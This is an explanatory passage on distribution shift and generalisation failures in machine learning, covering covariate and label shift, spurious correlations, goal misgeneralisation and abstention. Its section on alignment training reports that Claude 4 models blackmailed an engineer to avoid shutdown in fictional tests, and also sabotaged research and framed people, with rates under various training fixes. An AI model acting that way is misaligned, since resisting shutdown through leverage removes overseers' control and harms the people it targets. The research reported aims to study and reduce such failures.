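Using a learned system can also make the i.i.d. assumption false. Seldin's example is a system that predicts congestion on a computer network. If engineers reroute traffic away from the links where it predicts congestion, those links stay clear and the predictions turn out wrong. The system may have been accurate on past data, but those data came from a network where nobody was using its predictions to route traffic.

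Feedback can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Deng and Varzi describe predictive policing, in which police use arrest records to forecast crime and decide where to patrol. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other. If the system assigns patrols in those proportions, and arrests are proportional to patrols, the next year's records will again show about 60 and 40. The forecast will appear correct because it matches the arrest records, even though it wrongly predicts more crime in one district than the other.

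Collecting more arrest records would not correct this mistake, because the patrols affect every new record. The police would need data that do not depend on where they patrol, such as a survey asking randomly chosen residents of both districts whether they have been victims of crime.

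## Covariate shift and other changes between training and use

The i.i.d. assumption rules out any change between the data that developers collect and the cases a learned system is given in use. When the assumption fails, developers can sometimes still work out how many mistakes the system will make, but only if they know what has changed and what has stayed the same.

### Three kinds of change

Let x stand for an input, such as a patient's symptoms, and y for its right answer, such as the disease. A distribution gives a probability p(x, y) to every combination of the two, and there are two ways to break it into parts:

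p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often an input x occurs, and p(y|x) is how often y is the right answer for that input. In the other version, p(y) is how often y is the right answer overall, and p(x|y) is how often x occurs among cases with that answer.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.) Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Suppose a system uses people's smoking habits to predict whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke, but it does not change the risk for someone with given habits.

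In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose 80 percent of people with flu have a fever, and 5 percent of people without flu do. In summer, when 1 percent of patients have flu, about 14 percent of those with a fever have flu. In winter, when 20 percent of patients have flu, 80 percent of those with a fever have it. A fever is therefore much stronger evidence of flu in winter, even though flu causes fever equally often in both seasons.

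In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. If a new law lowers the income at which people start paying tax, some people who owed nothing last year owe tax this year on the same income. A system trained on last year's returns will predict that they still owe nothing, even if nobody's income has changed.

The kind of shift developers assume affects their predictions. If they treated the winter flu season as covariate shift, they would keep telling patients with a fever that their chance of flu was 14 percent. They could not detect the mistake from one season's data. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) explains that this is because anyone can convert either version of the formula into the other. Storkey advises considering what causes what. Smoking causes cancer, so the chance of cancer given smoking should be stable, whereas flu causes fever, so the chance of fever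 given flu should be stable.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) write in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost all real-world changes are an unknown mixture of all three kinds.

### Importance weighting

Suppose inputs come in two types, and a learned system gets 2 percent of type A and 20 percent of type B wrong. In the training and test data, 90 percent of inputs are type A and 10 percent are type B. In use, the shares are 40 and 60 percent. The system does no worse on either type than before, but its total error more than triples:

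measured error = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

error in use = 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8%

Under covariate shift, developers can calculate the 12.8 percent without knowing any right answers from the new setting. They count how common each type is in use, and give each test case a weight equal to its type's share in use divided by its share in the test data. The weight is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, for type A and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for type B. The weighted error on the old test data is then

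0.9 × 0.44 × 2% + 0.1 × 6 × 20% ≈ 12.8%

This method is called importance weighting. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed it for covariate shift in 2000. In general, the weight of an input x is its probability in use divided by its probability in training. The two-type version also assumes that the mix within each type stays the same.

Large weights make the result unreliable. If only 10 of 10,000 test cases were type B, each would need a weight of 600, and a single extra mistake among them would raise the estimated error by 6 percentage points.

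Shimodaira also used the weights in training, so that mistakes on inputs that are common in use count for more. Storkey argues that this compensates for rules that are too simple. If developers fit a straight line to a curve, the best line depends on where most of the inputs lie, so it helps to concentrate on the inputs that will occur in use. If the system can represent the curve and has enough data, it will learn the same curve from the training inputs as from the inputs in use.

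### Inputs that never occurred in training

Now suppose 5 percent of the inputs in use belong to a new type C, which never occurred in training, while A and B keep their proportions in the rest. The weight for type C would be 0.05 divided by zero, so no finite weight exists, and the test data contain no type C cases to weight. The total error is 0.95 × 12.8 percent plus 0.05 times the error on type C. Because the error on type C is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, developers can say only that the total is between 12.2 and 17.2 percent.

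Importance weighting therefore needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input met in use had some chance of appearing in training. In symbols, p(x) in training must be greater than zero wherever p(x) in use is. Covariate shift requires p(y|x) to stay the same, but the training distribution does not define p(y|x) for an input that has zero probability in training. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that any answer for such an input is then compatible with covariate shift.

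If engineers trained a missile detector on recordings without a moonrise, the moon's echo fails the overlap condition. The right answer for that echo was always "not a missile", but the recordings give no evidence for that answer.

This also depends on what the radar records. If the data include how long an echo continues after the transmitter goes off, the moon's 2.56 seconds is a new input. If they include only apparent distance and speed, some of the moon's echoes may give the same readings as a missile. Overlap holds for those readings because they occurred in training, but their usual source has changed from missiles to the moon, so the same moonrise counts as concept shift. Leaving a feature out of the data can therefore make a new input look the same as an old one that had a different correct answer.

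### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error in a new setting that does not assume covariate shift. It applies to every rule h in a chosen set of rules, such as all the ways of drawing one boundary between "spam" and "not spam". Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

error of h in use ≤ error of h in training + D + λ

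The error in training here means the true error over the training distribution. D measures how much the inputs differ between training and use. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in the set, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in use. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error in training and error in use that a single rule can achieve.

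The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So its error is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. That rate is at most D higher in use than in training.
3. In training, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors.

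Adding these up gives the error of h in training, plus D, plus the errors of h* in both settings, which are λ.

A spam filter might be trained on current users' email and then given to a new user. Developers can measure its error on the current users' email. They can estimate D without knowing which of the new user's messages are spam, by training a second program to tell the new user's messages from the current users' messages. The worse the second program does, the smaller D is. But λ is small only if a single rule suits everybody, which requires people to agree fairly well about what spam is. Developers cannot check that until the new user has marked some messages.

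The bound is usually too loose to give a useful estimate of the error, and is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. In the example with types A and B, D is 50 points if two of the rules disagree on every B and agree on every A. The bound is then at least 53.8 percent, while the true error is 12.8 percent. The sampling term can be even larger than D. It adds about 57 points at 95 percent confidence for a simple set of rules that each draw one flat boundary using nine features, with 10,000 inputs from each setting.

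### What data from the old setting cannot show

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift cannot take the place of D or λ, even though it guarantees that the answers have not changed. One of their examples works like a street with 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered houses. The system answers a yes-or-no question about each house, but its rules can only answer "yes" before some point on the street and "no" after it. The correct answer is "no" for every odd house and "yes" for every even house. The system is trained on the odd houses and then used on the even ones.

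The system learns to output "no" for every house, which is right for all the odd houses and wrong for all the even ones. Covariate shift holds because the correct answer for each house has not changed. D is tiny because any stretch of the street contains almost the same share of the odd houses as of the even ones. The problem is λ, which is 100 percent because no single point on the street gives the right answers for both sides.

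A better learning method would not help. A second street could have the same answers for its odd houses but "no" for every even house. A learner given the answers for the odd houses, and only the numbers of the even ones, would receive the same data on both streets. Whatever it predicts for the even houses, its error rates for those houses on the two streets add up to 100 percent, so it gets at least half of them wrong on at least one street.

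Overlap does not help much either if the overlapping cases are very rare in training. If one training case in a million came from an even house, the overlap condition would hold, but a developer with 10,000 cases would probably never see one.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also explains that, in general, covariate shift guarantees nothing if only one of D and λ is small. If both are small, that is enough for a guarantee, and covariate shift adds nothing. The survey notes that this can change greatly once a learner has some right answers from the new setting. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add that even under very strong assumptions about how the settings are related, the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

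Like the no-free-lunch theorems, these results concern the worst case. On most real streets, next-door neighbours resemble each other, and a system that relies on this will often succeed. But that resemblance is an assumption about the world that covariate shift does not include.

Importance weighting can also make things worse. In another pair of examples from the same paper, adapted to a street of 100 houses, the training data cover every house equally. The answer is "yes" for houses 1 to 70, "no" for 71 to 90, and "yes" for 91 to 100. The best rule of the same kind as before switches to "no" after house 70 and is wrong only for the last ten houses. Those are the only houses that occur in use.

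| Answers for houses 91–100 in use | Error without weighting | Error with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Still "yes" | 100% | 0% |
| Changed to "no" | 0% | 100% |

Weighting makes the system ignore the first 90 houses and learn "yes" for the rest, which works perfectly if the answers have stayed the same but fails badly if they have changed. Developers cannot tell whether the answers have changed from the old answers and the new house numbers, because these are identical either way.

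Every correction of this kind replaces the assumption that nothing changes with a model of how things change. In Jackson's scheme, importance weighting replaces "nothing changes" in W with "only the mix of inputs changes". The new assumption is weaker and so more likely to be true, but the old data still cannot confirm it.

### A small shift that reverses the error

Because λ is hard to check, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, looked for a bound that developers can calculate in full. They measure the shift by ρ, the average distance inputs have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one.

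A small ρ does not by itself guarantee a low error, as one of the paper's examples shows. A system always answers 0, and 0 is always right on the training distribution, so its error is zero. The inputs then move by an arbitrarily small amount, and every right answer changes to 1, so the error rises to 100 percent. The paper acknowledges that this increase comes from changing the answers, not from moving the inputs.

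To exclude such cases, Gokavarapu and colleagues assume covariate shift and give the bound

error in use ≤ error in training + ρL

where L limits how fast the penalty for a wrong answer can change as the input changes, with the right answer held fixed. This bound is false as stated. A system that always answers "no" has L = 0, because its output never changes, so the bound implies that no covariate shift can increase its error. But if "no" is right for every A and wrong for every B, moving from 10 to 60 percent type B raises its error from 10 to 60 percent.

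The proof wrongly assumes that each answer is equally likely to be right for both of the inputs it compares. One can repair the bound by assuming that this probability also changes only gradually from one input to the next, and adding a term for how fast it changes. The street with odd and even houses violates that assumption as badly as possible. Developers can calculate L from the system, but they need evidence about the world to know how fast the probability changes.

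### Shifts that occur naturally

Researchers have collected examples of shift from practice because theory cannot show which kinds are common. *WILDS* (2020) is a set of ten datasets that test systems on data from a new setting, such as tumour images from new hospitals, wildlife photos from new camera locations, and satellite images from new times and places. Systems trained in the standard way did substantially worse in the new setting on every dataset, and the gap remained even with methods designed to reduce it.

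Gardner and colleagues did the same for tabular data, which is data stored in rows and columns, such as bank and hospital records. In one of their 15 tasks, predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points at new schools. In another, predicting whether someone earns at least $56,000, it fell by about 1 point in a new region. They chose only tasks with a measurable drop in accuracy, so the results do not show how often shifts reduce accuracy. None of the 19 methods they tested consistently beat ordinary ones.

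Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), asked which part of the distribution had changed. They looked at 169 pairs of settings, mostly different American states, where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. For each pair, they used weights to concentrate on the kinds of cases common to both settings. If a system still did worse on those cases, the right answers for similar inputs must have changed. In 87 percent of the pairs, such changes in p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the drop. The paper also gives separate results for individual pairs, including one that the researchers constructed by changing the mix of ages:

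| Task and change of setting | Drop in accuracy | Share of the drop due to changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income, younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 points | 0% |

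Their explanation is that tables leave out factors that affect the answer. Two people with the same age, education and job may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ, and the table has no column for the local economy. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so the correct label rarely changes from place to place. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, gives the same explanation.

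Gardner and colleagues found the largest drops where p(y) had changed most. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to conflict with it. If people with the same recorded features earn less in Puerto Rico, then p(y|x) has changed, and so has p(y), the overall share of people with high incomes. This may also be why methods designed for label shift did not close the gap in their tests, since label shift requires p(x|y) to stay fixed.

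The kind of shift also affects whether old test scores can identify the best system. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the ranking of classifiers hardly changed. In Liu and colleagues' constructed age shift, accuracy in the old setting explained 84 percent of the variation in accuracy in the new one, but only 19 percent between California and Puerto Rico.

A 2025 revision of this study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), supersedes these results. It covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of settings and 45 methods. Changes in p(y|x) are still the most common kind, and methods designed to withstand shift still do no better than ordinary ones. Choices such as the type of learned system matter more than the range of shifts a method is designed to handle.

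### Newer systems

Since then, developers have built systems that learn general patterns from many tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the developers of these systems still assume that training and test rows come from the same distribution. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests two such systems on 14 datasets, some from WILDS, and reports losses of accuracy ranging from benign to catastrophic. This pretraining has therefore not removed the problem, although many shifts do little harm.

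Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's systems from April 2023 to May 2024. They trained small language systems on requests from one period, place or group of users, and tested them on requests from another. GPT-4o judged whether each system or one trained on requests from the new setting gave the better response. On average, the system trained on the old setting lost 73 percent of the comparisons, and it lost 88 percent when the groups of users differed.

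These figures measure how often the old system's response was worse, not how much worse it was. A system could lose 73 percent of the comparisons with responses that were mostly only slightly worse, and two equally good systems would each lose up to half. The systems had only 7 to 14 billion adjustable numbers, so the results are better evidence about small specialised systems than about the largest general ones.

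In all of this work, developers can observe a change in the inputs as soon as it happens, but a change in p(y|x) alone doesn't show in the inputs. A review printed in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that for TabPFN, one of the systems for tables, no method can detect such a change from the system's internal workings if p(x) stays the same. Someone has to collect correct answers from the new setting. Liu and colleagues found that even a few help a lot, and suggest collecting them where the answers have changed most. For the income system in Puerto Rico, that meant asking about college graduates in business and education jobs.

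## Spurious correlations learned from training data

Unlike the income system's table, a photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, but it also shows things that merely tend to appear with a particular label. A learned system may rely on those things and fail where that correlation doesn't hold.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. It arises because a third factor affects both, or because of how the data was collected, and not because one causes the other. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human births in European countries reasonably well, perhaps because large countries have more of both. The prediction works while conditions stay the same, but bringing more storks into a country would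 not increase births.

A feature can be a sound guide to the answer without causing it. For example, the correlation between fever and flu is not spurious, because flu causes fever.

### Birds and backgrounds

A standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of images that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. They put most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, so the link between bird and background came entirely from how they made the images.

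Suppose the bird matches its background in 95 percent of the images, in both the training and the test data. A system could label the birds by background, by shape, or by some combination of the two. With invented but plausible figures, the accuracy of each rule might be:

| Images | Background only | Shape only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird matches background (95% of images) | 100% | 93% | 99% |
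| Bird does not match (5% of images) | 0% | 93% | 40% |
| All test images | 95% | 93% | 96% |

The rule that uses both features makes the fewest mistakes overall, so training favours it and it has the best test score, even though it gets most of the mismatched birds wrong. In a zoo where half the birds stand on the "wrong" background, its accuracy would fall to about 70 percent, while the shape rule's would stay at 93 percent.

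Developers can discover the problem by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background, and reduce it by giving the mismatched images more weight in training. Both methods require someone to have thought to record each image's background.

A spurious correlation exists within a single dataset, while covariate shift is a change from one dataset to another. Moving the system to the zoo is a covariate shift because only the mix of images changes. Without that move, the system would keep scoring 96 percent, and few people would notice a problem.

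Spurious correlations are a different problem from label noise and lack of data. Mislabeling a few images at random reduces accuracy, but it doesn't make any particular feature misleading. In a set of only twenty images, most of the waterbirds might happen to have a cloudy sky behind them, and collecting more images would remove that coincidence. But if a million more images were generated the way the Waterbirds training set was, bird and background would still match in 95 percent of them.

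### Chest X-rays and hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a system on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new images from both and on images from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the system gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect system.

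The system scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. This link between hospital and diagnosis arose partly because many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because the labelling method there also counted cases where a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

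A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained a separate system to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified more than 99.9 percent of images from each of the two. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source with at least 95 percent certainty.

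The system's score of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images was misleadingly high because recognising the hospital helped it. That is no help when every image comes from the same hospital, and the system scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The fall to 0.815 in Indiana therefore does not mean that it read X-rays worse there.

In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. They chose 10,000 patients from each training hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5 percent, the system scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates raised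 the score on the training hospitals. It probably also lowered the score in Indiana, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so the margins of error for the two Indiana scores overlap.

Systems for detecting COVID-19 had an even stronger version of this problem. Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, and developers often took them from one collection and the healthy images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) showed that such systems relied on image features unrelated to the disease. Janizek used the term "worst-case confounding" for this situation, in which a system can succeed just by recognising which dataset an image came from (Allen School, 2021).

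Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes a team that built hundreds of slightly different systems and found that they did worse on new datasets. But a drop in performance isn't always evidence of a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 system's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. That dataset covered a longer period, so the disease, the patients or the treatments may have changed.

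A system can score well at a new hospital without having learned to recognise the disease. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. For example, doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a system could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well on X-rays from many hospitals and still miss the patients who most need the diagnosis, those in an emergency department who have not yet received a tube.

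The designers at Thule left the moon out of a description they had written, whereas the training procedure found the rule connecting pneumonia with Mount Sinai without anyone writing it. That rule was true of the data. The developers wrongly assumed that whatever predicted pneumonia in those data would predict it elsewhere, an assumption that belongs in Jackson's W.

### Equal scores, different rules

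In the bird example, the rule that did better on the test failed at the zoo. Sometimes a test cannot distinguish between the rules. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on the test but behave differently in use.

They illustrate the idea with an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and stays infectious for 10 days on average. In the early weeks, infections grow at a daily rate of

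0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2

If each person instead infects 0.7 others a day but stays infectious for only 2 days, the growth rate is 0.7 − 1/2, which is also 0.2, so both cases fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard epidemic equations, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5 percent in the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two, but collecting more early case counts would not.

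D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in learned systems. They trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random numbers that the training procedure starts from. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated images. Systems for diagnosing eye disease likewise differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

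A hospital that trains a system twice and gets the same test score both times cannot assume that the two versions are interchangeable. Developers can run further tests to choose between them, but only for differences they have thought of.

### Looking for links that last

One response is to train the system to ignore a specific feature. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body. Technicians often take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand, so the direction can predict illness without any information about the lungs. The researchers trained the classifier so that a second program could not predict the direction from the classifier's output. This improved results at outside hospitals, but the researchers had to know about the cue first.

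Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019 as a way to find lasting correlations without specifying which ones are spurious. The method needs training data from several settings and searches for features whose relationship to the answer is the same in all of them.

Suppose the background matches the bird's habitat in 95 percent of the images in one collection and 80 percent in another. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, a bird pictured on a water background has a 95 percent chance of being a waterbird in the first collection and an 80 percent chance in the second. A certain beak shape might mean a 93 percent chance in both, so the method should use the beak shape and ignore the background.

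More exactly, it divides the system into a part Φ that extracts features and a part w that turns them into probabilities. Writing Rₑ for the penalty for inaccurate probabilities in setting e, it solves

minimise R₁(w, Φ) + R₂(w, Φ) + …

on the condition that, for the chosen Φ, no other w would do better in any of the settings. The background fails this condition because the best w would say 95 percent in one collection and 80 percent in the other.

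Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, which a system had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so that shape alone could give at most 75 percent accuracy. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 90 percent of the time in one training set and 80 percent in the other, but only 10 percent of the time in the test. A system trained in the ordinary way scored 87 percent on the training data and 17 percent on the test. The new method scored 71 percent on the training data and 67 percent on the test.

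Later results were less encouraging. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that even in a simple linear case, the method may need more training settings than there are misleading features. They also showed that in more complicated cases it can fail badly when the new setting doesn't resemble the old ones, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Pritish Kamath and colleagues found that the practical version, which approximates the strict condition, can do worse than ordinary training on problems very similar to the coloured digits. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had helped invent the method, compared many methods of this kind and found that none clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training.

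The method can also discard a good feature. In the earlier flu example, a fever was much stronger evidence of flu in winter than in summer. Given data from both seasons, the method would reject fever as unstable, although it is a real symptom. But the method would keep the chest tube if every hospital in the training data treated collapsed lungs the same way.

Invariant risk minimisation assumes that whatever stayed the same across the training settings will stay the same in the next one. This assumption is more plausible if the training settings differ from one another in the same ways that the next setting will differ from them. Developers have to judge whether they do from what they know about the subject, such as hospitals or birds.

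### Keeping the skill but missing the goal

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a programmed reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. "Goal" here means the result that the agent's behaviour is directed towards, whether or not the agent wants anything.

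In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so collecting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, it still got past the obstacles competently but tended to ignore the coin and run to the end of the level.

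The reward was for collecting the coin, so it expressed what the designers meant, unlike the specification in Smith's factoring example. But the agent had no reason during training to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Di Langosco and colleagues suggest that running to the end was easier to learn.

They then trained a series of agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often this happened, the less often an agent ran past the coin. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reproduced the original result and found that modest variety in the coin's position was enough to prevent the failure. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

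That remedy works because the designers knew which two things to separate. Even if they hadn't known, an agent might notice in a new setting that the two no longer occur together. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and reports that it went for the coin. But from the new levels alone, the agent could learn only that the coin and the end of the level are different goals. To choose the coin, it needed some further assumption about what the designers wanted.

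In a maze experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. This counts as a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape rather than the colour, which always appeared together in training.

### Sentence form in place of meaning

Language models can learn some misleading correlations even when they are trained on very large amounts of text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

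To study the effect, the researchers gave each of 17 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, its own sentence form. They trained three sizes of the OLMo-2 language model on 21,606 examples, then asked for the same facts using sentence forms from other topics. Accuracy fell from 92–94 percent to 40–51 percent, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing a key word with its opposite, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", hardly changed the answers when the sentence form belonged to the topic.

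The Paris example makes the effect look stronger than it was. Nonsense sentences produced the expected answer only 13 to 24 percent of the time. "France" is also a reasonable guess when someone seems to be asking a question about Paris. The fall in accuracy on meaningful sentences is better evidence, though the researchers had built the link between topic and form into the training data.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in systems that had not received this special training. When OLMo-2 had to judge whether a message was positive or negative, its accuracy fell from 85 to 48 percent with sentence forms from other tasks. When it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 61 to 46 percent, but the accuracy of the much larger Llama 4 Maverick fell only from 84 to 81 percent. Language systems can therefore rely on sentence form, but the extent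 varies considerably between systems and tasks.

### How far alignment training carries over

Alignment training is meant to make a system behave as its developers intend, including in situations the training did not cover. But examples of good behaviour usually fit more than one rule. A system that refuses to blackmail anyone in ten thousand training stories may have learned to act ethically, or it may have learned only to refuse in stories of that kind.

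Anthropic encountered this problem with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the alignment training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the system could act on its own using tools such as email. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude, so its good behaviour was partly tied to the name.

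The team tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
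| The same, with responses that discuss the ethics | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the system only discussed it. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like material, and it also led to better behaviour on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so it made the test less useful as a warning without making the system much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

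Giving reasons seems to have been important. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. In other experiments, training on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not target blackmail. Making the training data more varied by adding descriptions of tools to ordinary conversations also improved behaviour in the tests, even though those conversations did not need the tools.

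Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why these methods work, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. They also ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized systems from one company.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) gives an example of underspecification in alignment training. Two systems first learned from documents describing different sets of values, then received identical alignment training. They adopted different values in new situations because the alignment examples fitted either set, and the earlier documents determined which one each system applied.

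A model can also generalize from its training data more broadly than intended. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code made it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, even though the training examples were all about code.

Anthropic had not solved the problem by the end of 2026. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which the most direct method also failed to generalise. One reason Lindsey gives for studying the inner workings of such systems is to predict how training will affect their behaviour.

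*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results for ten specific faults, including deception and flattery. AI agents designed training methods to reduce each fault on several public tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on systems up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and the additional tests measured the same faults. Improvements carry over more easily from one test of deception to another than from conversations to a system that can send email and act for itself.

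## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Nobody can train a system for every situation it will encounter, but gaps in its training would do less harm if it could detect unfamiliar situations and leave those decisions to a person. Borning complained in 1987 that computers lacked this ability, writing that a system pushed past its limits "will typically not indicate that something has gone amiss". The warning program at Thule, for example, reported radar echoes from the moon as missiles.

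Researchers have worked on two partial remedies. Abstention means a system declines to answer or passes the case to a person. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs of a kind that was absent from, or extremely rare in, the training distribution. A system that detects such an input can then abstain.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a program should abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the most probable answer has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

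1 − p < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c

A penalty of 0.1 for declining to answer means that passing ten cases to a person is as bad as making one mistake. The system should then answer only if p is above 0.9. A warning system that reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty would answer under this rule. The classifier from the earlier example, which gave the moon's echo a 0.91 probability of being a missile, would also answer.

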